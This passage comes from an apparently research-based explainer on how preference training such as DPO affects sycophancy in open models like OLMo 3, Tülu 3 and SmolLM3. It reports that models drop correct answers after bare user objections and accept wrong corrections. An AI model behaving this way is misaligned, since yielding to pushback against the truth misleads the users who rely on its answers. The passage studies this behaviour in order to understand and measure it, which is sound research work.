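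The apparent contradiction therefore comes mostly from one behavior in one model. DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to drop a right answer after a bare objection, and SycEval doesn't include bare objections. It would be useful to test SmolLM3 on them too, because part of its preference data also pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B. Its SycEval score fell during preference training, but it might have become more likely to give in to bare objections.

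Firmness probably doesn't explain the rise in OLMo 3. If DPO made OLMo 3 firmer, as it did with OLMo 2, the model should have changed its answers less often. But firmness could hide some of the effect of preference training in tests where the score stayed flat or fell, because SycEval and Blank's test both count only changed answers.

SycEval also measures warranted agreement, by having the user correct answers that are wrong. After DPO, OLMo 3 accepted fewer of these good corrections (71%, down from 76%) and slightly more bad ones. Tülu 3 accepted more good corrections (79%, up from 70%) and fewer bad ones. These comparisons are approximate, because the set of questions a model gets wrong changes between stages, but they suggest that preference training can make a model either better or worse at telling when the user is right.

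High sycophancy after SFT is also compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, because optimization can amplify a habit that began earlier.

### What these models leave untested

The checkpoints that Yang and Blank compared across stages have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but only in pretrained and finished versions. Larger models may respond differently to preference training. Most of the factual tests have short, checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about sycophancy in longer answers, such as a paragraph of advice that plays down a risk.

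Human raters played little part in these preference stages. The data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or from pairing a strong model with a weak one, and SmolLM3's data built on Tülu 3's. So the results can't show whether human choices would have made the models more or less sycophantic. DPO and APO also train the policy directly on the pairs, so none of these experiments tests a separate reward model, or a policy that writes new answers and learns from the scores they receive.

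Blank's explanation could still apply to human comparisons. The derivation uses only the Bradley-Terry model, so a reward model trained on the same pairs could in principle learn the same scores. The effect should be weak when raters compare answers from a single model, because neither answer comes from a more sycophantic writer. It could be stronger on a site like Chatbot Arena, where voters compare different models. If voters usually prefer the more capable model, and that model also gives in to users more often, training on their votes could pass on that tendency even though they never saw it. Blank and colleagues didn't test this.

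The stages are also not fully separate, because much of the SFT data in these open models consists of answers written by stronger models that had already gone through preference training. An open model can therefore pick up sycophancy during SFT that came from preference training of another company's model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. As a preliminary check, they scored a dataset of human-written preferences and found that it activated their sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data. However, that direction also gives high scores to math problems about a farmer's cattle, so the lower activation may not mean less sycophancy.
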